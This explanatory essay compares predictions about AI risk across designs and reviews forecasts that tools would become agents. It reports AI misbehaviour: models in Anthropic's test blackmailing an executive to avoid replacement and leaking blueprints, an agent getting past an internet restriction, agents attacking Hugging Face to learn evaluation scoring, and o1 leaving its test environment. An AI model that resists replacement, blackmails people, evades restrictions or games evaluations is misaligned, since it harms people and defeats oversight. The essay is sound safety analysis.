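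Yudkowsky made one prediction that depended on architecture. He imagined a successor called Living Zero, which never stops learning, and expected it to end the world while text-only transformers were still poor at engineering. Humans learned to investigate causes by handling objects, and he saw no series of small steps by which a network could learn this from text. Shah thought text would eventually be enough, and that someone would find a way to let models think longer about harder problems. Models now do roughly this by producing long chains of thought. But Yudkowsky had said that his prediction might no longer apply after even small changes to the architecture, so it is hard to say which later models it covers.

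### An AI that learns like a brain

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a new kind of AI, which he calls brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI), to overtake language models. Its design would resemble MuZero's, with a learned model of the world, a planner, and a critic that estimates how much reward each option will bring. A reward function would take the place of innate drives such as hunger. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) predicts that a superintelligence of this kind would by default lie, cheat and steal whenever doing so benefited it, and would not care whether anyone lived or died.

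Byrnes bases his main argument on how an AI finds effective actions, not on a comparison with the brain. An AI that builds companies for years or invents new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random. Byrnes thinks that in practice it must either search for actions that achieve its goals or copy what skilled humans would do. He believes that language models get nearly all their ability from copying, and that they are not ruthless because the people they copy mostly aren't. A brain-like AI would have to search. Programs that learn from rewards are notorious for exploiting gaps in their objectives, and Byrnes expects that a brain-like AI given a rule against lying would learn to avoid getting caught instead.

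On Byrnes's account, humans run on the same kind of algorithm, yet most are not sociopaths. He attributes this to social instincts that evolution gave them, which an AI would lack unless somebody worked out how to build them in. He is trying to do this himself. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he starts from a working brain-like AI that is indifferent to human welfare and considers what reward function and training would change that.

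Byrnes expects language models either to stay close to what humans already know or to turn into the ruthless kind of system. He imagines sealing millions of them in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to see whether they have invented new sciences. Humans did something like this without outside help. To do the same, the models would have to keep learning from their own ideas, and something would have to select which ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that this selection must depend on whether the ideas work, or errors will pile up. Over the centuries, it would come to matter more than the human text the models started with.

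Commenters on the post criticized the choice between copying and searching. One pointed out that people learn a great deal from being surprised, which is neither. The same commenter suggested that developers could keep training an AI's character while it learned. Suppose the original training used 100 units of data and each later round adds 10. After 90 rounds, the original data make up 10% of the total, and after 990 rounds only 1%. But if a twentieth of each new round is character training, character training never falls below 5% of the total. Developers could choose to counteract the dilution Byrnes fears in this way, though a share of the data is only a crude measure of influence, and nobody knows how much would be enough.

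Another reader asked why an AI couldn't imitate the way humans invent things, including their scruples. Byrnes replied that a language model could read the diaries of 1,000 people learning category theory, a branch of mathematics, and learn the subject and its common misconceptions. He didn't think it would learn how to work out a subject that nobody had invented yet.

Byrnes made this claim in February 2026, and it is the part of his case that new models can most easily overturn. His account of where models' abilities come from is also vulnerable, because developers now devote a growing share of training to reinforcement learning. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he wrote that many of the reasons for feeling good about current language models were becoming less applicable. His account could be tested by comparing models that start from the same training on text. Those that then get more reinforcement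 learning should be more ruthless.

### A planner with written objectives

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, proposed a similar design in a 2022 paper on autonomous machine intelligence, and he has much higher hopes for it. The system learns a world model by predicting abstract summaries of what it will observe. To choose an action, it uses the model to predict where several sequences of actions would lead and picks the one with the lowest cost. Designers write part of the cost function, and a learned critic estimates costs further into the future.

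LeCun calls such systems objective-driven. He expects them to be controllable because they can only pursue their objectives, and designers can include guardrails among those objectives. A language model has no comparable place for a rule, since it produces its answer one token at a time without checking what the whole answer would lead to.

This reasoning is sound if the written objective captures what people want and the world model predicts correctly. Byrnes disputes the first condition. He counts LeCun's design among those that would be ruthless by default and argues that the obvious ways to write a kinder objective don't work.

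The second condition can fail even when the guardrail is well chosen. Suppose the bridge program scores each plan by the days of work it needs plus 1,000 times the predicted chance of a flood, and picks the plan with the lowest total. Bringing stone from a distant quarry takes 100 days and carries no flood risk. Taking it from the hill above the village takes 60 days, so the program will choose the hill if it predicts a flood chance below 4%. Its world model has no data on digging away a hill and predicts 1%, which gives the plan a score of 70. If the real chance is 50%, the correct score is 560, but the program still chooses the hill while applying the guardrail exactly as written.

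A defender of the design could reply that engineers will notice and correct such mistakes while the systems are still weak. Yudkowsky would reply that at some point a mistake kills everyone. Neither answer depends on the system's diagram, which is nearly the same for LeCun's planner and the scaled-up MuZero. The two sides mainly disagree about whether people can write a good enough objective before the planner becomes too powerful to correct.

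### A predictor meant to have no goals

Yoshua Bengio wants to avoid building the planner. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts the world without trying to change it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe the design in more detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). Several of them work at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI.

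The system first rewrites its training material as statements that are either true or false. A web page claiming that a bank is about to fail becomes "this page claimed on this date that the bank is about to fail". It records something as a plain fact only if it comes from a direct measurement, a proof or a computation. The Predictor then learns to estimate the probability of any statement, given the data. This includes judging whether a claim is true, since its truth might explain why people made it. A user can therefore ask whether the bank is about to fail and get the probability that it is, whereas a language model might give the answer people usually write.

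Ordinary code determines whether to release the answer. It first queries the Predictor for how much releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm (the natural logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm). If the chance of harm is 0.1% when the system withholds the answer and 1% when it releases it, the log-odds rise from −6.91 to −4.60, an increase of 2.31. A system with a limit of 2 on this increase would withhold the answer.

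Bengio and colleagues predict that such a Predictor could forecast what liars and schemers will do without scheming itself. Their main reason is that its training does not depend on what happens after people use its answers. The data are fixed in advance, and developers are not allowed to choose between two saved versions by checking which did better in use. This removes the incentive that led one of the bank forecasters to cause bank runs.

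They then put a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

All the Predictors that a random starting point could give can be grouped by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any of these groups, and C is how many times larger training can make that fraction. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a catastrophe would require many mistaken safety judgements that all fit together. If it takes 20 mistakes and each has an independent chance of 1 in 10, R is 10⁻²⁰, and the risk would still be negligible if training multiplied R by a million.

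The result in this example depends heavily on the mistakes being independent. If a single flaw can cause all 20 mistakes and 1 Predictor in 1,000 has it, R is at least 0.001. With C at 1,000, the formula then gives no upper limit below 100%.

This counting argument has the same weakness as the one for schemers. Nearly every rule that fitted the addition network's examples fails on new sums, yet training found the simple one that works. A simple rule could also produce a coordinated set of wrong safety judgements, even though training never rewarded them. Bengio and colleagues allow for such accidents in C and argue that C is probably small, but nobody has measured it because nobody has built the system. They list requirements for the software that rewrites the training material, but do not give a finished algorithm.

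The formula also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of any agent that people build around the Predictor. The plan includes such agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent-like scaffold proposes installing a software patch and the Predictor forecasts the consequences. The whole system can have a goal even if the Predictor has none.

### How each method goes wrong

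Yudkowsky's scenario extrapolates from a small system that works. The usual mistake in such extrapolation is to attribute to the mechanism something that came from the test. The score is the whole point of a video game, so a program that pursues it without restraint looks good at the game. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a program that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran to the end. Anyone extrapolating from its earlier success would have expected it to go for the coin. The experiment supports Yudkowsky's view that systems learn goals other than the ones they were rewarded for, but it counts against treating a trained program as a small AIXI, because AIXI would have gone for the coin.

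AIXI and the perfect reasoner that Bengio's Predictor approximates are both idealised systems, but AIXI maximises reward while the perfect reasoner only reports probabilities, so they lead to opposite predictions about highly capable AI. People who argue from an ideal tend to overlook how far the real machine will be from it. Bengio and colleagues at least try to bound the danger while the machine still falls short of the ideal, which is why they need C and R.

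Arguments from the brain to AI most often go wrong in choosing which features to carry over. Byrnes carries over the learning algorithm but not the social instincts. Someone else could argue that an AI would care about people because most humans do, and humans are the only general intelligence we know. Deciding between these analogies requires knowing what causes humans to care about each other. Byrnes has a theory about this that neuroscientists could in principle disprove.

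LeCun argues from the stated objective, which risks confusing what the designers wrote with what they meant. Most neural networks have a further gap between the objective used in training and what the network learned. LeCun's planner largely avoids this second gap because it uses the written objective each time it acts, though its learned critic could still go wrong.

### One request, five systems

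The differences become clearer if every system gets the same request: "produce a plan to obtain many paperclips by tomorrow". Suppose there are only three plans, with these made-up figures:

| Plan | Paperclips if the user follows it | Chance that the user follows it | Chance of serious harm if followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: order from nearby shops | 20,000 | 95% | Almost none |
| B: order from every supplier in your employer's name, which may bankrupt the firm | 5 million | 10% | 40% |
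| C: the same as B, without mentioning bankruptcy | 5 million | 97% | 40% |

A system that scores plans by what happens if the user follows them will rate B and C equally. If it instead scores them by how many paperclips it predicts will exist after the user reads the plan, A scores 19,000, B 500,000 and C 4.85 million, so it chooses C. A system that scores plans by how likely the user is to accept them also chooses C, by a small margin over A. A system that rejects any plan with more than a 1% chance of harm chooses A.

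The request does not determine which of these scores applies. The scaled-up MuZero and the brain-like AI receive the request as one more observation, and their score comes from whatever their developers rewarded. The table below covers the case where the developers rewarded MuZero for paperclips and the brain-like AI for approval. Cells marked † are inferences from the designs, and the others rest on published arguments.

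| System | Predicted output | Grounds | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer language model | Something like A, perhaps with a question about how many the user needs † | Training on text favours the usual reply, and user ratings favour a helpful one | It often proposes schemes like C, unprompted † |
| Scaled-up MuZero | C † | Yudkowsky's comparison with AIXI and the Goombas | Larger versions leave obstacles alone when removing them would raise the score and nobody has penalised it † |
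| Brain-like AGI | C, or A if the user is likely to check † | Byrnes's claim that searching for reward produces ruthlessness | It stays honest when lying would pay and go unnoticed, though nobody has given it social instincts † |
| Objective-driven AI | A † | LeCun's claim that a planner can only pursue its objectives within its guardrails | It finds plans that satisfy every guardrail and still do the harm that the guardrails were for † |
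| Scientist AI | Probabilities of success and harm for whichever plans the scaffold proposes, with B and C withheld † | Training that ignores the consequences of its answers, and the guardrail | It underestimates harm again and again in ways that favour one outcome † |

Anyone can check the first row today by asking a chatbot. It would help to ask for a better plan as well, because Veedrac's language model answered a similar question with a script.

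The two rows that predict C are harder to test, because a system that avoids getting caught will give the user plan A whenever it expects a check. Even a hundred sensible answers would not show that Byrnes was wrong. Researchers would have to create a situation in which the system gains by hiding the risk, make it believe that nobody will notice, and know the actual risk themselves. They can already do this with small programs that learn from rewards, but the result might not hold for large ones.

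### Whether today's models are evidence

People who use a capable and friendly AI every day wonder whether its successors will be friendly too. *interview with steven byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) came about because the interviewer was surprised that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had become so capable while still behaving well, and wanted to know how much this should change his estimate of the risk.

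Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, argued that evidence from current AIs should hardly change estimates of how unbuilt designs will behave. The old warnings concerned systems that can model the world and secretly plot, as humans can. Researchers who found language models reassuring argued that nothing inside them plots in this way. Ruthenis agreed, and concluded that language models were not the kind of system the warnings were about. In his view, the properties that make them safe also stop them from inventing new fields of science, so removing that limit will also remove the safety.

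He worried that a researcher who had correctly concluded that language models are safe might later, while improving them, change the architecture to remove some limitation without noticing that her argument for safety depended on that limitation. She would still think of the result as a language model with a small change.

This is a good warning about architectural arguments. For example, the argument that a model's planning will be readable holds for a transformer that reasons in text but fails once the model can pass vectors from one step to the next. But it doesn't follow that we can learn almost nothing from current models. Ruthenis's claim is also nearly impossible to test, because he can say of any well-behaved system that it isn't general enough yet. Evidence against it would require a system that invents new fields on its own without plotting, and researchers would have to be able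 to tell that it wasn't plotting.

The first reply to Ruthenis's post challenged the link between ability and hidden plotting, arguing that a language model might be able to automate research while doing all its serious planning in words that people can read. The commenter gave this about a 15% chance. Another reader thought it much more likely, citing Merrill and Sabharwal's results on what transformers can compute with and without a chain of thought, and added that similar limits apply to state-space models such as Mamba. A third reader thought Ruthenis's conclusion still held despite these objections, and replied that developers were not, by default, on course to get chains of thought they could rely on.

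Later evidence is mixed. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 wrote out much of their planning, which fits the first commenter's scenario. But GPT-6 Astra can apparently do, without writing anything down, tasks that take people at least several minutes, so developers can't assume that hidden reasoning will stay weak. The attack doesn't refute Ruthenis either, because he had called language models safe only under the training methods of 2023, and developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning.

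The first commenter also thought that "nearly no data" was an exaggeration, and that careful experiments on current models could teach us more than watching how ChatGPT behaves. Ruthenis conceded that he might have chosen the title partly to attract attention, but he still held that we have little evidence that a future AGI will share the limitations of today's models.

How far test results from existing models apply to a future design depends on how likely that design is to share whatever causes the behaviour. Suppose tests show that language models hide their plans in 2% of cases, and you would have guessed 30% for an unfamiliar design without any tests. If the next design has a 90% chance of sharing the cause, your estimate should be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.8%. If the chance is 50%, the estimate is 16%, and if it is 10%, the estimate is about 27%. Ruthenis in effect puts the chance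 of a shared cause close to zero for every behaviour that matters.

A single figure for how predictable all behaviour is would be hard to defend. In the matched comparisons, a change of architecture barely affected average scores on standard tasks but ruined a model's ability to look up a phone number. If a model flatters people because they rated flattering answers higher, any design trained on the same ratings is likely to do the same. But if a model shows its plans only because it has to write them down, we can't expect a design that doesn't have to write them down to show them.

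## Forecasts that tools would become agents, and what happened

Some writers predicted that once AI tools became good, people would turn them into agents, while others expected them to stay tools. Most predictions about designs that don't exist can't be checked yet, but these forecasts are easier to judge because they concerned what people would do with the tools, and the years since 2023 provide evidence about both.

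### Speed and learning

The best-known forecast is in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. It was online by August 2017, before anyone had built a large transformer language model, though Gwern has revised it since. The essay argues that agents will beat tools because they act faster and learn better, and neither argument depends on a particular architecture.

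The argument about speed uses Amdahl's law, an engineering rule about processes with several steps. If you keep speeding up one step, the others take up a growing share of the total time, and each further improvement achieves less. Suppose an AI drafts a contract in nine minutes and a lawyer approves it in one:

| Speed of the AI | Minutes per contract | Lawyer's share of the time |
|---|---|---|
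| As now | 10 | 10% |
| 10 times faster | 1.9 | 53% |
| 100 times faster | 1.09 | 92% |

At first, a firm that drops the lawyer saves a tenth of its time. Once the AI is 100 times faster, dropping her makes the firm 12 times as fast, and some firms would do it even if the contracts got worse. Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading, where a person who causes half of the delay keeps the firm from ever trading more than twice as fast, however fast its software becomes.

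The person using a tool may also stop improving on its output. In "advanced chess", where players can consult a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players chose among moves suggested by several programs. From about 2007, according to Gwern, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

Gwern conceded that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters might slow the adoption of agents or stop it in places, but expected the pressure to adopt them to continue. This is a prediction about buyers and sellers, and it assumes that they compete, that they value getting something done more than getting advice about it, and that the machine can act well enough.

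The argument about learning starts from the observation that an agent can do whatever a tool can, because it can always limit itself to answering questions. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Gwern expected the agent to be much better, mainly because it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the temperature, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a glue fails. Given results from temperatures picked at random, it needs roughly a thousand to find the answer to within a degree. If it can choose each test, it needs only ten, because it can try 500, then 250 or 750, and keep halving the range.

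AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, shows the same advantage in practice. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, as a tool might. Playing against itself then took it from professional level to well beyond any human.

But Gwern counts many things as actions, including where a network directs its attention, how long it computes, which examples it trains on and how many layers it has. A route planner could benefit from all of these and still only display a route. The argument shows that choosing and experimenting help to produce a capable system, but not that the finished system has to act on the world.

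### Why tools might have been enough

Karnofsky did not expect tools to become agents. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he wrote that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", because practically all existing software could run that way and usually did. Critics had told him that a tool would need to collect data, which is an action. He replied that it could treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more. Its users could then give it more freedom in one domain at a time, no longer reviewing particular steps once they had proved reliable.

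Others had told Karnofsky that teams racing for power would build agents anyway. He did not rule this out, but he thought that a programmer who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of short-sighted greed, and that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. One reader of the repost replied that cars, trading programs and guided missiles were already becoming agents because this made them faster and more capable.

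In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) gave a more developed picture of a world without a dominant agent. He imagined a growing collection of AI services, each for a particular task, such as translation or engineering design. One service would develop new ones, so the collection as a whole could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could. People would still build agents, but as one kind of product among many, and progress would not depend on them.

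Drexler's example of a safe service is language translation. An excellent translator needs to know an enormous amount about the world, but that knowledge doesn't give it any task besides translating. He also argued that an adviser can aim to give advice that would work well if followed, without aiming to make the user follow it. This is the difference between the two bridge programs. He thought that general-purpose agents would add no compelling value to what services already provided, and that competition would give people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. He did not think this world would be safe, since someone could use the same services to help build a dangerous agent.

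The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023), in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, agreed with Gwern that people would build useful agents but disagreed about where their intelligence would come from. With a forklift, Barak can lift more than a champion strongwoman, and he thought a large text predictor could be a forklift for intellectual work. An agent built on GPT-4 would consist of the predictor, whose training had used 99.9% of the computing power, plus a light layer of further training and prompts.

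His reason was that training on existing text can make trillions of small corrections to a model, too many to make by having the model act and wait for a reward. He also concluded that if many agents get most of their intelligence from the same kind of predictor, a world with many competing agents is more likely than one dominated by a single agent.

A commenter replied that Barak's claim was either less interesting or less true than he thought. The commenter argued that text prediction might mostly produce intelligence without agency, but that people could easily turn the result into an agent and had commercial reasons to do so. The commenter's example was AutoGPT, then a few months old.

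### From AutoGPT to coding agents

AutoGPT was free software that ran a language model in a loop. The user typed in a goal, the model wrote the next step, and the software carried it out and returned the result to the model. AutoGPT attracted huge interest in the spring of 2023 but seldom finished anything difficult. Those who had followed the debate drew opposite lessons, some from how quickly people had tried to turn a tool into an agent, and others from how badly such a knowledgeable model acted on what it knew.

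Developers then began to train models by reinforcement learning on problems that take many steps. The evaluation group METR has tracked the results by time horizon, the length of task a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

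That is at least 270 times as long as GPT-4's horizon three years earlier, which means the horizon doubled about every four and a half months. The exact rate is uncertain. A correction in March lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length.

Programmers have handed over more of their work to AI than almost anyone else. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic was describing its own product, and its staff are unusually keen to use it.

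Business in general has moved more slowly. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Gwern was right that tools would move towards becoming agents, but the economic advantage is hard to see in these figures so far.

Amdahl's law may explain part of the delay. In September 2026, MIT Sloan described a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that found AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Output would rise by 30% if writing code had originally taken about 36% of the time and AI made it 2.8 times as fast without speeding up anything else. The study did not measure that share, and more activity is not the same as more speed, but the gap is roughly what one would expect when people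 still have to decide what to build and check that it works.

People also remain involved in the most advanced uses. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". According to Help Net Security, people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

Gwern's concession about rare disasters has also proved relevant. Later that month, after an agent got past a restriction on its internet access, OpenAI said it would pause any training, evaluation or use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India. A leading AI company had in effect gone back to running its best models as tools rather than agents, at least for a while.

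### How the forecasts did

Gwern's argument about speed has held up well. People turned tools into agents as soon as they could, using an architecture that was hardly known when he made the argument. Karnofsky's default picture has held up badly, although tool mode still exists in the sense he meant, since anyone can ask a chatbot for a plan and ignore it. His suggestion that users would drop human review one step at a time also fairly describes how many programmers use coding agents, which require permission for each command until the user turns that requirement off.

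Gwern's argument about learning is harder to score. In 2023 the most broadly capable systems had learned mainly by predicting a fixed collection of text that they had not chosen. This surprised anyone who expected tools to be less intelligent than agents. Gwern answered in a later addition to the essay that learning to imitate agents from a record of their behaviour is itself a form of reinforcement learning. One can define it that way, but then a text predictor's success counts as evidence that agents are more intelligent, and it is hard to say what would count as evidence against that claim. The later gains from rewarding models for solving long tasks support his argument without any redefinition.

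They also complicate Barak's view. He was right that agents would be built on top of large predictors, as nearly all of the leading ones are. But his 99.9% figure was for the models of 2023, and developers have since devoted a growing share of training to reinforcement learning. If prediction takes 999 units of computing and later training takes 1, prediction's share is 99.9%. That share falls to 91% if later training grows to 100 units, and to half if it grows to 999. His point about waiting for rewards also applies less to programming and mathematics, where software can often check an answer in seconds.

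The rest of the system could still matter even if the predictor used nearly all of the computing power. AutoGPT already had such a predictor, but it lacked most of what makes a current coding agent useful, such as the ability to notice an error and try something else.

Drexler's forecast is the hardest of the four to grade. He had expected many specialised systems, but a single language model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. By 2023, he thought general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed. But companies mostly sell agents as services that do a limited job for a customer and then stop, and AI development now depends heavily on AI services that write code and generate training data. His claim that general agents would offer no compelling value looks doubtful now that the leading companies are all trying to build them, though it isn't clear that an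 agent that fixes one bug at a time is what he meant.

### What changed, and what stayed the same

To use this record as evidence about methods of prediction, one has to know which part of the design changed:

| Stage | Architecture | Training | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT, 2023 | Transformer | Text prediction, then human ratings | A new loop with saved notes and web access |
| Reasoning models, from late 2024 | Transformer | New rewards for solving problems in many steps | At first mostly a chat window |
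| Coding agents, 2026 | Mostly transformers, with reports of looped layers | More of the same, including practice with tools | Command lines, automatic tests and teams of agents |

The architecture changed least. By Pachocki's account, the depth of OpenAI's networks is still within a factor of two of GPT-4's, while the time horizon has grown several hundredfold. So someone in 2023 could not have worked out whether future systems would be tools or agents from knowing that they would be transformers, but could have made a good guess from Gwern's argument about speed, even without knowing anything about transformers.

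The forecast that tools would become agents succeeded without knowledge of the architecture, but this success has two limitations. Almost every system in the record has a similar design, so we can't tell from the record whether other designs would have developed the same way. The forecast also succeeded because it was about companies and customers, whose motives we understand fairly well. It didn't cover what AI systems would do once they could act.

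### Blackmail in a fictional company

Those who warn about capable AI go further and say that agents will resist being switched off and will remove people who stand in their way, whatever goal the agents have. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in 2025, tested 16 language models from several developers for such behaviour.

Each model played Alex, a program that read a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. The emails revealed that an executive called Kyle intended to replace Alex that afternoon, and that Kyle was having an affair. In some versions the researchers had also told Alex to serve American interests while the company was moving away from them. In a separate scenario, a supposed rival firm that shared Alex's goal asked for confidential blueprints. The researchers ran each version 100 times per model. Results for six of the models were as follows:

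| Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leaked blueprints: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When there was neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one run leaked a document.

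These figures don't estimate how often an agent would commit blackmail in an ordinary office. The researchers had repeatedly rewritten the scenarios to make two Claude models misbehave. They had also closed off the honest options by implying that colleagues had failed to persuade Kyle and that the rest of the board could not be reached. When models had an ethical way to reach their goals, they generally preferred it. Anthropic knew of no such misbehaviour in real use at the time.

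But many models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead, so the behaviour was not just a failure to understand the rules. Even with added instructions that included a ban on using personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate was still 37%, down from 96%.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, arranged in four opposing pairs, and it leaked the blueprints at least occasionally under every one. This fits the general arguments that any strong goal gives a planner a reason to do harm. But the content of the goal also mattered a great deal, since the rate ranged from 84% for a goal about individual autonomy to 2% for one about putting ethical principles first.

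When the models had no assigned goal, GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero, while Claude Opus 4's barely fell. The general arguments don't explain this difference. Architecture doesn't either, because all six models in the table are transformers, as far as outsiders know. The difference probably comes from training.

### The stories a model falls back on

Anthropic later investigated whether its training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that a gap in safety training was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat without tool use. When a model was put in charge of an email account, it fell back on what it had learned from text about how AIs behave in dramatic stories, much of it science fiction.

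Two results are evidence against the idea that the model simply worked out how to protect its goal. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario was called something other than Claude, although a planner's reasons for avoiding shutdown shouldn't depend on its name. Training a model on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

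The researchers then compared several ways of fixing the problem in Claude Sonnet 4, which took the bait in 22% of runs on average across three tests:

| Additional training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining in similar situations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
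| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is the most surprising. In those conversations a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, as a tool would, yet what the model learned carried over to acting by itself. Yudkowsky had told Shah he expected planning ability, but not good behaviour, to carry over to new domains. Some good behaviour did carry over here, but the step from advice about dilemmas to fictional emails is much smaller than the step from emails to designing microscopic machines.

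These results also limit what Barak's figure can be used for. Even if the predictor supplies nearly all of an agent's intelligence, further training on three million tokens, a tiny fraction of the text that a large model learns from, can determine whether the agent blackmails someone.

The Next Web (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's own score is less reassuring because Anthropic had trained it on invented situations much like the test. Sonnet 4.5, released slightly earlier, had the same kind of training and almost never resorted to blackmail, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. These low scores show that training can remove a particular behaviour, but an agent will meet situations that its developers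 did not anticipate.

Byrnes's theory predicts that more reinforcement learning should make language models more ruthless. In the Anthropic experiments, the models' behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning. This is only weak evidence against a simple version of his claim, because Anthropic was also rewarding good behaviour at that stage and the tests were short.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved real computers instead of a fictional office. METR concluded in August that OpenAI's agents seemed to have acted mainly to understand how the evaluation would score them. Their behaviour looks more like a habit from training that rewards high scores, combined with enough persistence to get around obstacles, than like a machine defending its existence or a character from science fiction. Soares had predicted the persistence from the ability to do long tasks, but nobody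 could have inferred the focus on scoring from that ability alone.

The general arguments therefore have some support. They predicted that agents are likely to misbehave when somebody blocks their goals or threatens to switch them off. But they don't predict how often this will happen, and modest changes in training reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour from 22% to about 1%. Someone who believes that superintelligent agents will be ruthless can reply that none of these models is superintelligent, and that a more capable one might learn to pass the test without changing its aims. The experiments can't exclude this, because they tested only models whose misbehaviour people could still detect.

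### Whether an agent can still be a tool

Some people deny that any of these systems are agents. In *AI is not an agent*, Anoush Margaryan (2025) argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention, adjusts its own conduct and reflects on itself, and that machines can't currently do these things. She is responding to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had said that AI is an agent because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. She worries that calling AI an agent takes agency away from people and in practice gives it to whoever designs and controls the machines.

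*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests instead that an AI can become more than a tool. It cites OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test, and draws a comparison with a screwdriver that can plan its way out of the toolbox. It also repeats the general argument that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven.

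Much of this disagreement is about what "agent" means. Margaryan reserves the word for beings with minds of a certain kind, while engineers use it for any program that chooses and carries out a series of actions. A coding assistant that works alone for an hour and then deletes the wrong folder can be a tool in her sense and an agent in theirs.

Whether machines show forethought is partly a question of fact. In one demonstration of the blackmail scenario, Claude Sonnet 3.6 listed five possible responses to its replacement, noted the advantages and drawbacks of each, and chose to threaten Kyle. Margaryan could call this an imitation of forethought, and no experiment described here would prove her wrong. But to predict what the program will do next, it is enough to know that this process leads it to send the threat, whether or not the forethought is real.

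Margaryan recommends that AI remain firmly under human control, and Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably agree. The recommendation is misleading only if a reader takes it as a forecast and concludes that a system will wait for approval because it is a tool. Predicting whether it will wait requires looking at the permissions in its scaffold and at what its developers rewarded.
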